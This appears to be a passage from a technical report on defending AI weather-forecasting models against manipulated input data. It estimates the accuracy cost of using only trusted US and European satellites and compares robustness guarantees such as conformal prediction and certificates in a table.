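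Another option is to accept data only from trusted sources. Imgrund and colleagues consider this necessary for safety-critical uses such as military and space operations, although it may make forecasts less accurate. They count 49 weather satellites run by US agencies and 14 by European ones, out of nearly 100 worldwide. Suppose 100 satellites and the background all give equally good estimates of a temperature. Keeping only the 63 US and European satellites raises the error of the analysis by 26%, which shortens the useful lead time by about eight hours if errors double every day. Keeping only the 14 European ones shortens it by about 33 hours. Real satellites differ in what they measure, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller. This approach offers no protection once an attacker gets into a trusted source, unlike taking the median of forecasts from separate groups of sources.

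### The assurances compared

| Assurance | What it promises | Against which changes | Cost | Shown on a full weather model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction from a fixed record | The interval contains the outcome in 90% of comparable cases | Ordinary errors like those in the record | A record of past errors; wide intervals if the model is poor | Yes, on a regional model |
| Conformal prediction with continual correction | 90% coverage over a long period | Any, but the misses can all fall on the days of an attack | A separate correction for each place, variable and lead time | Yes, on GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM |
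| Robust conformal prediction | At least 90% coverage on average, even under attack | Every change up to a stated size | A bound for the network; intervals 64 to 74% longer in one small test | No |
| Proxy certificate | False approvals for at most 5% of inputs on average | Every change up to a stated size | Full certificates for a few hundred past inputs; fewer approvals | No, only on image and text classifiers |
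| Adversarial training and denoising | Nothing; measured errors are lower | The attacks used in the tests | Retraining and extra solver runs | No, only on small neural operators |
| Robustness to realistic errors | An estimated probability that an error changes the answer | Random errors from an assumed distribution | Many runs and a good description of the errors | No, but ensembles do something similar |
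| Check against a physics-based model | Nothing; a conflict may reveal a problem | Changes that affect the two models differently | A second forecast and a rule for conflicts | Not against an attack |
| Trusted sources only | Excluded sources cannot affect the forecast | Any change to the excluded data | A less accurate analysis | Apparently not |
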